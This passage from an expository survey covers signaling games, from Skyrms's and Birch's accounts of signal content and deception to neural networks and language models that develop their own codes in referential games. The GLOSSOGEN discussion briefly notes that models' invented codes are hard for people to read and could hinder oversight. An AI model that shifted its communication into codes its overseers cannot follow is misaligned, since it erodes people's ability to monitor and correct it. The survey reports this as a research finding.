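Skyrms thought his measure also covered propositional content, the kind a sentence has, which can be true or false. On his account, a signal's propositional content is that the actual state is one of those the signal doesn't rule out. In partial pooling, for example, *a* means "state 1 or state 2".

On Skyrms's account, no signal can be false. *Propositional content in signalling systems* (Birch 2014) explains why. A signal is false only if it is sent in a state that its content rules out, but its content rules out a state only if nobody ever sends the signal in that state. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and sometimes give the leopard call on seeing a cheetah. We would like to call this a mistake, but on Skyrms's account the call means "leopard or cheetah" and is true. Franke notes that random error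 makes the problem worse. If senders have even a small chance of sending any signal in any state, no signal rules out anything, and every signal is trivially true.

Birch rejects the obvious repair, which is to count a state as ruled out if the signal makes it very unlikely, say below 1 percent. He takes his reasons from the philosopher Fred Dretske. One is that a signal could then carry each of two pieces of information without carrying both, since two facts that are each 99 percent certain may be only 98 percent certain together.

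Birch's solution is to define a signal's content as the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which each state has its own signal. A population that uses the leopard call almost only for leopards is close to one that uses it only for them, so the call means "leopard", and a monkey that gives it on seeing a cheetah is wrong.

This works well when a population is close to a signaling system, but Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, show that it can fail elsewhere. If senders in the earlier partial pooling code use *b* 49 percent of the time and *c* 51 percent in state 3, and receivers answer *a* slightly more often with act 1 than with act 2, the nearest signaling system is the one that uses *b* for state 2. Birch's account then implies that *b* means state 2, which is hard to accept because senders never use *b* in state 2 and often use it in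 state 3.

Birch himself raises a different difficulty, which he cannot solve. Whether each state has its own signal depends on how the theorist divides up the states. If leopards and cheetahs count as one state, "large cat", then the monkey made no mistake. The same problem affects Skyrms's measure and any other account based on information.

### Content from function

On Ruth Millikan's view, a signal's content depends on its function for its receivers, that is, on how they act on it and why doing so has helped them. When a vervet gives the snake call, the others stand up on their hind legs and look down into the grass. This response has helped them because there was sometimes a snake, so the call means "snake" even if most calls are false alarms. Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed amending this view to consider what keeps a signal in use now rather than why it first evolved, because signals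 can change their meaning.

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, turned this idea into a calculation. Their baseline is what each player would earn if the receiver ignored all signals and did the best he could. They then find the states in which the sender uses the signal and both players earn more than this baseline. The signal's functional content is a list of weights for these states, adding up to one, that reflect how much each state contributes to keeping the signal in use. For *a* in partial pooling, the baseline is 1/3 and both players average 1/2 in states 1 and 2, so each of these states gets a weight of 1/2. The signal means "state 1 or state 2", as it does for Skyrms. But a signal can now be false, because senders may use it in a state that contributes nothing to keeping it in use.

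Shea and colleagues intend their definition to supplement Skyrms's measure, and they think that signals have both kinds of content. Perfect miscoordination shows why one might want both, since the signals there have full informational content but no functional content. However, their definition applies only to a system at an equilibrium maintained by a selection process. Most of the student groups in the three-state experiment were still improving after 60 rounds, so by this definition their signals had no functional content, even though they were already helping the students succeed.

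### When interests conflict

False signals matter most when the sender can gain from them, which cannot happen in Lewis's game. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied a game in which the state can be any point on a scale. The receiver wants an act that matches the state, while the sender wants one that is somewhat higher. They found that signals can still be informative, but only coarsely, and that they become coarser as the gap between the two preferred acts grows.

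In their best-known example, the scale runs from 0 to 1, every state is equally likely, and the loss from a miss grows with the square of its size. Suppose the sender wants the act to be 0.1 above the state. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would exaggerate them. The most informative equilibrium has one signal for states below 0.3 and another for states above. The receiver answers with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. When the state is exactly 0.3, the sender wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two acts, so he has no reason to prefer either signal. In every other state, he prefers the signal assigned to it. If he wants acts 0.25 or more above the state, the signals carry no information.

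Godfrey-Smith and Manolo Martínez asked in 2013 how little common interest informative signaling requires. They sampled many games and measured common interest by how closely the two players agreed in ranking the acts in each state. The share of games with an informative equilibrium rose steadily with common interest, but a few games had one even when common interest was zero.

Deception can therefore be part of a stable code. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Franke gives a game with the same structure. States 1 and 2 each have probability 2/5, and the players agree about what to do in them. State 3 has probability 1/5, and in it the sender wants act 1 but the receiver would be better off with act 2. The sender uses *a* in states 1 and 3. A receiver who responds to *a* with act 1 is right two times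 out of three, so he does better to keep doing it. If state 3 became more common than state 1, he would stop.

Skyrms says that a signal carries misinformation if it raises the probability of a non-actual state or lowers the probability of the actual one. The signal is deceptive if, in addition, the sender systematically uses it in a way that benefits him and harms the receiver. The misinformation condition is very weak. In Franke's game, even the honest use of *a* in state 1 meets it, because *a* also raises the probability of state 3. The honest use differs from the deceptive one in who gains.

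The definition also covers cases where nothing false is conveyed. In one of Skyrms's examples, the sender uses one signal for states 1 and 2, and the receiver responds with a compromise act that earns the sender 10 and the receiver 8. If the receiver knew the state, he would choose an act that earned him 10 and the sender 2. The sender is concealing the state, but this does not seem to be deception in the same sense as the firefly's flash. Godfrey-Smith suggested that the firefly's use of the signal would undermine the code if it became more common, while the vague signal helps to maintain it. Franke replies that the vague signal can fail in the same way. With these payoffs, the receiver would abandon the compromise if state 1 became more than four times as likely as state 2.

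Skyrms and Barrett later accepted that a signal's content can differ from the information it carries. They take content from the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. "Wolf" gets its meaning from people who want to warn others, and it would keep that meaning even if false alarms became more common than in the story. In the same way, the *Photuris* flash means "I am a *Photinus* female ready to mate", which is false. The method of Shea and colleagues assigns the flash the same content, since the receiver gains nothing when it comes from a predator. Skyrms and Barrett admit that their proposal assigns no content when there is no situation of common interest, so it would assign none to the signals in Godfrey-Smith and Martínez's rarest games.

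Skyrms and Barrett also show how lying can be learned. Some capuchin monkeys give false predator calls to scare dominant monkeys away from food. In the model, two urn learners first develop a code for "predator" and "no predator". The sender then learns when to override it. A quarter of the rounds offer a safe chance to lie, and senders learn to take it about 90 percent of the time on average. The receiver still does nearly as well as possible in 97 percent of runs, because the calls are honest in the other rounds. If chances to lie become much more common than one round in four, the code breaks down.

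### From signals to sentences

A signaling system pairs signals with acts, but most sentences don't call for any particular act. The usual response to "It rained in Boston yesterday" is just to believe it. In 1975 Lewis therefore extended his theory, defining a language as a function that assigns to each sentence the possible worlds in which it is true. A population uses a language if its members have a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language, sustained by an interest in communication. Speakers try not to say things that are false in the language, and hearers believe that what others say is true in it.

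This required changing the definition of convention, because people don't choose their beliefs by preference. Lewis now said only that expecting others to conform gives each person a good reason to conform too, whether by believing something or by doing something.

Wayne Davis and Bernard Williams doubt that there is any such convention. Nearly every driver wants to avoid a collision, but many speakers want to deceive, and a hearer's trust gives them a reason to lie. The capuchin model suggests that a code can survive a fair amount of lying because honest uses are common enough to make trust worthwhile, but the liars' reasons don't help sustain it. So the objection is a problem for Lewis's claim that the convention gives everyone a reason to be truthful, but it doesn't show that a language needs universal honesty.

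Stephen Schiffer and John Hawthorne have pressed a more serious objection. Speakers can understand endlessly many new sentences, so they can't have a separate convention for each. Some grammatical sentences are so long that if anyone uttered one, we would assume the speaker had some other motive and wouldn't trust them to be telling the truth. Truthfulness and trust therefore can't explain what such a sentence means. The natural explanation is compositionality, which means that the meaning of a complex signal depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Conventions could then attach to words and ways of combining them, but Lewis's theory attaches them to whole sentences.

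Barrett tried to produce compositional signals in the signaling game. One version has four equally likely states and two senders, each with only two signals, so neither sender can identify the state alone. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) illustrates the game with a professor who wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. In one possible signaling system, the first sender reports the garment and the second reports the color. Each signal carries one bit, and together they carry the two bits the receiver needs.

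Franke and the philosopher Travis LaCroix object that the receiver hasn't learned what the parts mean. Suppose the second sender replaces "red" with "rouge", which the receiver has never heard. Someone who understood the parts would still know from "dress rouge" that the professor was wearing a dress. But the receiver in Barrett's game has an urn for each pair of signals and none for single signals, so it responds to the new pair by guessing among all four acts. Half of the messages now contain the new word, so this receiver loses one bit on average, while one who understood the parts would lose only half a bit. The same doubt applies to Chen's two-part signals if the receiver learns a response to each whole combination. In experiments, however, people readily reuse the parts of invented signals.

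Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms had already responded in 2020 with more elaborate games, in which the players sometimes need only the color or only the garment. Two of the games have a rule against unnecessary signals, and in the third every signal reduces the payoff. Senders learn to leave out the unneeded word, so receivers learn to respond to single words. Franke's own solution was to let a success with one signal also strengthen similar ones. Freeborn objects that this builds the similarities into the learner.

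Freeborn offers two simpler receivers. One, the minimalist, has an urn for each word and none for pairs. If it merely pooled the balls from two urns, it would choose the red dress only half the time, because the "red" urn would contain equal numbers of balls for the red dress and the red suit, and the "dress" urn equal numbers for the red dress and the blue dress. Freeborn adds a rule that strongly favors whichever act has the most support. With this rule the players can reach a signaling system, and the switch to "rouge" loses about half a bit of information.

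The generalist keeps track of single words and of pairs, and reaches a signaling system as often as Barrett's receiver does. When "rouge" appears, if the generalist learns every pair containing the new word from scratch, it loses a whole bit, as before. It loses only half a bit if it starts by assuming that the new word is independent of the old ones. So besides remembering the parts, the learner needs a rule for using them in a new combination. Freeborn supplies this rule, so the players do not learn it.

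Freeborn meets the test that Franke and LaCroix set, but only for the simplest kind of composition, in which each word contributes its own piece of information. A "red dress", for example, is a thing that is red and is a dress. In "only child", by contrast, "only" contributes no information by itself and instead changes the meaning of "child".

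## Signaling games played by neural networks and language models

The urn learners of the earlier sections keep a separate urn for every state, so what they learn about one state doesn't carry over to the others. This works for a handful of states but not for photographs, since a learner may never see the same photograph twice. A neural network applies the same adjustable weights to every input, so training on one picture also changes its response to similar ones. Since about 2016, researchers have had such networks play Lewis's game with images and objects that have many features, and more recently they have tried language models.

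### The game as a training task

In a referential game, the receiver must pick the sender's target from several candidates. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) uses two photographs of different kinds of thing, such as a cat and an apple, as the candidates. The sender network receives both photographs, is given the identity of the target, and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver network receives the symbol and the two photographs, which are in random order, and picks one photograph.

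| Lewis's game | Referential game |
|---|---|
| **State** | The target and the other candidates |
| **Signal** | A symbol, or a string of symbols, with no meaning at the start |
| **Act** | Picking one of the candidates |
| **Payoff** | 1 to both networks if the receiver picks the target, otherwise 0 |
| **Strategy** | The probabilities that a network's weights give to each symbol or pick |

The receiver already knows part of the state, because it sees the candidates. The symbol only has to separate the target from the distractors, which can take much less information than describing the target in full. Some experiments therefore use a reconstruction game, which is closer to Lewis's original game. The receiver sees no candidates and must work out every feature of the object from the message.

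Networks usually learn by backpropagation, which traces an error back to each weight and adjusts the weight slightly to reduce it. A discrete symbol blocks this. A tiny change in the sender's weights either leaves the chosen symbol as it was or replaces it with another, so the receiver's error doesn't change gradually in a way that training could trace back. The sender learns from the reward instead, by a method called policy gradient. The standard version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. With two common additions, it changes the sender's weights θ after each round like this:

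θ ← θ + α[(r − b) ∇ log π(m|x) + β ∇H]

Here π(m|x) is the probability that the sender sends message m when it sees x. The gradient ∇ log π(m|x) is the direction to move the weights to make that message more likely. The weights move in that direction if the reward r is above the baseline b, usually the average reward in other rounds, and in the opposite direction if r is below b. The larger the difference, the further they move. H is the entropy of the sender's choices, which is high when the sender spreads them over many messages. The last term therefore keeps the sender from settling on one message too early. The constants α and β set the step size and the weight of the entropy term.

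Suppose a sender is equally likely to send either of two symbols in a given state, the baseline is 0.5, the step size is 1, and there is no entropy term. If the sender tries *b* and succeeds, the probability of *b* in that state rises to about 0.62, and if it fails, the probability drops to about 0.38. In the basic urn model, a failure changed nothing. With the baseline, a failure makes the symbol less likely to be sent again in that state, much as it did when Barrett removed a ball after each failure.

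The receiver is easier to train. Lazaridou and colleagues trained both networks with REINFORCE, but later experiments often give the receiver the right answer after each round and train it by ordinary backpropagation. Experimenters can also replace the discrete symbol with a continuous approximation during training, so that the receiver's error can pass back to the sender. The sender then learns much more from each round than whether it succeeded. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), researchers in reinforcement learning typically think of communication this way, treating a costless message as a differentiable part of the system and asking whether the system will learn to use it during training.

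### Success without shared concepts

After 50,000 updates, the networks of Lazaridou and colleagues chose the right photograph 99 to 100 percent of the time. The photographs covered 463 kinds of object, yet one design of sender used only two symbols, which Lazaridou and colleagues thought roughly separated living from non-living things. To reach 99 percent with two symbols, the sender must choose its symbol by comparing the two pictures. If each kind of object had a fixed symbol, the two objects would have different symbols in at most about half of all pairs. The receiver would have to guess in the rest, so it would be right only about 75 percent of the time.

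Bouchacourt and Baroni's *How agents see things* (2018) confirmed this with a different sender that used more symbols. Trained networks given pairs of random noise patterns in place of photographs still succeeded 95 percent of the time. When the experimenters swapped which pattern was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 percent of pairs.

They also compared which images each network represented as similar. The sender and receiver matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98, but each had a correlation of only 0.33 with the image features it had started from. In both networks, the representations of two avocado photographs were very different, while those of a cabin in a field and a telephone were nearly the same. Lazaridou and colleagues had tried to prevent this by showing the sender and receiver different photographs of the same kinds of object, but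 in Bouchacourt and Baroni's replication, networks trained that way still succeeded on 87 percent of the noise pairs. The networks had developed a new convention that worked by Lewis's standard, but "avocado" would be a poor translation of any of its symbols.

### Messages about new objects

Compositionality should help a sender describe things it has never seen. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues tested this with a reconstruction game in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020). Each object had two to four attributes, and the networks trained on 90 percent of the possible combinations. For example, they might see blue triangles and red circles in training, but blue circles only in the test.

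When there were enough possible objects, the networks handled new combinations almost perfectly, but their codes were often not compositional. Chaabouni and colleagues used three measures of compositionality, including topographic similarity, which is high when similar objects get similar messages. At least one of these measures correlated significantly with success on new objects in only 4 of 141 settings, about as many as expected by chance. Strongly compositional codes usually generalized, at least when each position in the message stood for one attribute, but many other codes generalized just as well.

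Chaabouni and colleagues also found that new networks learned the more compositional codes more easily. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) disputes that this is a general rule. In its experiments with hand-made codes, networks could learn a non-compositional code as fast as a compositional one or faster, depending on the task.

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, offered an explanation for the missing correlation. They showed that the error the networks minimize in a reconstruction game is the sum of two parts:

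error = H(X|M) + E[D(ρ\*‖ρ)]

The first part is the uncertainty about the object X that remains given the message M. It is zero when every object has its own message, as in a signaling system, and largest under total pooling. The second is the average distance between the best possible interpretation of each message, ρ\*, and the receiver's actual interpretation, ρ. The receiver can reduce only the second part, while the sender can reduce both because it can also change its messages to suit the receiver.

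In their main experiment, Rita and colleagues trained the networks on 4,000 of a million possible objects. The sender soon developed an unambiguous code, even for objects outside the training set. But the receiver overfitted to the training objects, and the sender then adapted to the receiver's peculiarities. When the researchers restarted the receiver after every change to the sender, and stopped training it before it overfitted, the code improved. A new receiver that learned the code identified 95 percent of the attributes of new objects, up from 58 percent, and topographic similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.39.

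Compositionality and generalization were now correlated. Rita and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments didn't show this correlation because ordinary training always overfits, which leaves too little variation between runs to detect it. This explanation is plausible for simple objects with separate attributes. With photographs, however, controlling the receiver improved generalization without a matching gain in topographic similarity, so that measure may not capture the structure of those codes.

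### Recent codes from scratch

Networks can also end up pooling. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026), a sender inferred a rule for transforming colored grids from a few worked examples and described it in eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. The receiver then had to apply the rule to a new grid. When the sender learned only from reward and training mixed simple and complex rules from the start, it drifted toward sending nearly the same message for every rule, and the receiver learned to ignore the messages.

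Capone found two remedies. Starting with single-step rules, where a constant message does noticeably worse than an informative one, raised success on new three-step rules from 2.3 to 15.8 percent. Rewarding the sender directly for messages that depend on what it sees gave 15.0 percent. Even a channel that carried real numbers instead of symbols reached only 19.2 percent, so most of the difficulty came from the task. A different set of rules never led to pooling, and Capone could not predict which sets would.

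These codes were new, and fresh receivers could learn the successful ones, but they had few of the features of human language. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) tried to produce more human-like codes by varying the settings of an ordinary referential game over more than 1,100 trials. They scored each code by training a small language model on 15 million symbols from it and measuring how much this helped the model learn human languages afterwards.

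The best codes did better than all the earlier artificial ones in the comparison. They also beat a sample of Hindi, which does unusually badly on this test, but not Mandarin, French or Arabic. Good codes used about 1,000 different symbols, whereas most earlier experiments had produced fewer than 70. But the score depends only on patterns in the messages, not on what the messages refer to, so a code could do well and still divide up the world as strangely as Bouchacourt and Baroni's networks did.

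In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on English color names from records of people playing a referential game, then trained them further with REINFORCE as they played together. The networks tended to use more specific names when the other colors were similar to the target, as people do, and their naming changed with the distinctions they needed to make. Because the networks started with a human convention, the study models how an existing convention adapts but does not explain how that convention arose.

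### Language models as players

A language model is closer to the player Lewis had in mind because it can understand the rules and reason about earlier rounds, and its weights don't change during the game. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had pairs of copies of GPT-5.4 mini play 200 rounds with eight objects, each red or blue, circular or square, and small or large. The receiver chose among four of them. They instructed the sender to give different objects different codes, much like Lewis's restriction to admissible strategies, and the receiver to rely on past successes, which is what Lewis called precedent.

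Every model saw the last 20 rounds. Some also had a private notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote after each round. The table gives the success rate over the last 50 rounds, averaged over eight runs in the first row and three in each of the others. Guessing would give 25 percent.

| Possible messages | Recent rounds only | With notebook |
|---|---|---|
| **8** | 54% | 54% |
| **25** | 75% | 87% |
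| **27** | 66% | 65% |
| **64** | 58% | 76% |

With eight messages for eight objects, a perfect code must use every message. If two objects came to share a message early on, the sender and receiver rarely started using the leftover one, and their communication usually stayed poor. This resembles partial pooling among urn learners, and spare signals helped in both cases.

The results are too mixed to support Talebirad and colleagues' conclusion that memory matters more than the number of messages. The notebook made no difference with 8 or 27 messages, and the gap at 64 comes from three runs whose results varied widely. A longer history doesn't seem to substitute for notes, though. With 64 messages, the models' success rate was 52 percent whether they saw the 20 most recent rounds or the 40 most recent, with one run of each.

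The pairing of messages with objects was new, but the models already had the concepts "red" and "circle" from human language. Even so, they mostly memorized a message for each whole object. In one of the few exceptions, the sender wrote in its notebook that *A* meant red and *D* meant circle. The receiver instead kept a list of whole messages, and still succeeded 88 percent of the time.

*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of models a harder task. Only one model can observe a sick alien, and only the other has the treatment manual. Both send messages, and every character uses up time. The task is fictional because models given a real medical case relied on what they already knew.

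With plenty of time, the models wrote in English and nearly always succeeded. They developed their own codes mainly when time was short and they could also discuss their messages between rounds, and even then they failed in most runs. The codes often had separate parts for details such as which side of the alien to treat and for how long, and the models could sometimes combine these parts in new ways. People would struggle to read the messages without first studying the code, which could make such agents harder to oversee.

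The conventions were new, but the models had agreed on them in a language they already shared. Unlike the speechless elders in Russell's parliament, they could already talk, so their agreement doesn't help explain how a first language could begin. The models also drew on English for their codes, for instance by using *L* for "left". Two models that know English are likely to find this choice salient, whereas Bruner and colleagues gave their students arbitrary symbols.

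To study how the codes spread, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced the observer after 14 rounds with a newcomer shown up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, so they were learning the convention from precedent. They also asked their partners what unfamiliar codes meant. Some codes were much easier to learn than others. In one pair, the success rate was 97 percent with a newcomer and 85 percent when the original partners continued. In another, the rates were 55 and 94 percent. Llama 3.3, a weaker model that never developed its own code, could partly learn one from others.

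### New partners and conflicting interests

Whether a code works with new partners matters especially in Cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Allan Dafoe and colleagues, 2020) sets out the field's aims and lists communication among the basic capabilities for cooperation, along with understanding, commitment and institutions. Even agents who want the same thing need some common ground for their signals to mean anything to each other. Lewis's game is the simplest case in which agents have to create that common ground themselves.

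A sender and receiver can learn to succeed without interpreting signals the same way. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, studied simple reward learners, more like the urn learners than neural networks, that take turns as sender and receiver. There are two states and two acts. The sender can't see the act, the receiver can't see the state, and at the start neither knows which act fits which state. Over 1,000 runs, pairs learned to succeed every time, but the receiver did what the sender would have done on receiving the same signal only about half the time.

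Suppose two agents, A and B, take turns as sender. A may use *x* for a red light while B uses it for a green one, and each can still learn the right response to the other's signals. Nothing makes the two signaling systems match, so they match about half the time. "Misunderstanding" is perhaps too strong a word for a mismatch, since each receiver still responds correctly. Mismatches can't arise in Lewis's game because each player has a fixed role.

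The mismatch becomes a problem when another agent joins, because a newcomer who hears *x* from both A and B can't respond correctly to both. When Kondylidis and colleagues added a third agent to their pairs, the average reward was still only 80 percent of the maximum after 10,000 more rounds. Groups that had three agents from the start, all of whom played with each other, avoided the problem almost entirely. The third agent can respond correctly to A and B only if they use the signals alike. The same is true for every other pair, which pushes all three toward one code. When two of the three never played each other, the mismatch returned.

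Communicating with people is even harder for neural networks. Lazaridou and colleagues tried to make their networks' code readable by devoting half of the sender's training to naming photographs in English. People shown one of its words and two new pictures chose the target 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. In one case, the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people who saw it chose correctly. They relied on the conventions of English, which the sender had extended to new cases. More recently, according to Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, Jones and colleagues (2026) had people and models describe abstract shapes to each other, and found that people formed conventions with people and models with models, but mixed pairs did not.

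Cooperative AI also studies agents whose interests partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. One can announce that he will drive straight, but the other may pretend not to hear. In such cases agents may need commitments they can't easily break, or signals that are hard to fake.

Talk can still help a good deal when goals conflict. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of language models negotiated over how to allocate resources, with or without a chance to exchange messages first. Messages raised joint efficiency, a measure of how well the pair did together, from 56.8 to 87.2 percent when their goals were fully compatible, and from 18.0 to 63.2 percent when their goals were most competitive.

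The comparison is limited because the pairs without messages played only four games in each condition, always against a copy of the same model. Better results also don't show that the models told each other the truth, or even that the content of the messages caused the improvement. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) treats strategic content and the mere presence of text as separate possible causes of a message's effect. Since the negotiators already shared a language, the experiment can't show whether agents with conflicting interests would develop one, or whether their signals would become coarser as their interests diverged, as happens in Crawford and Sobel's model.
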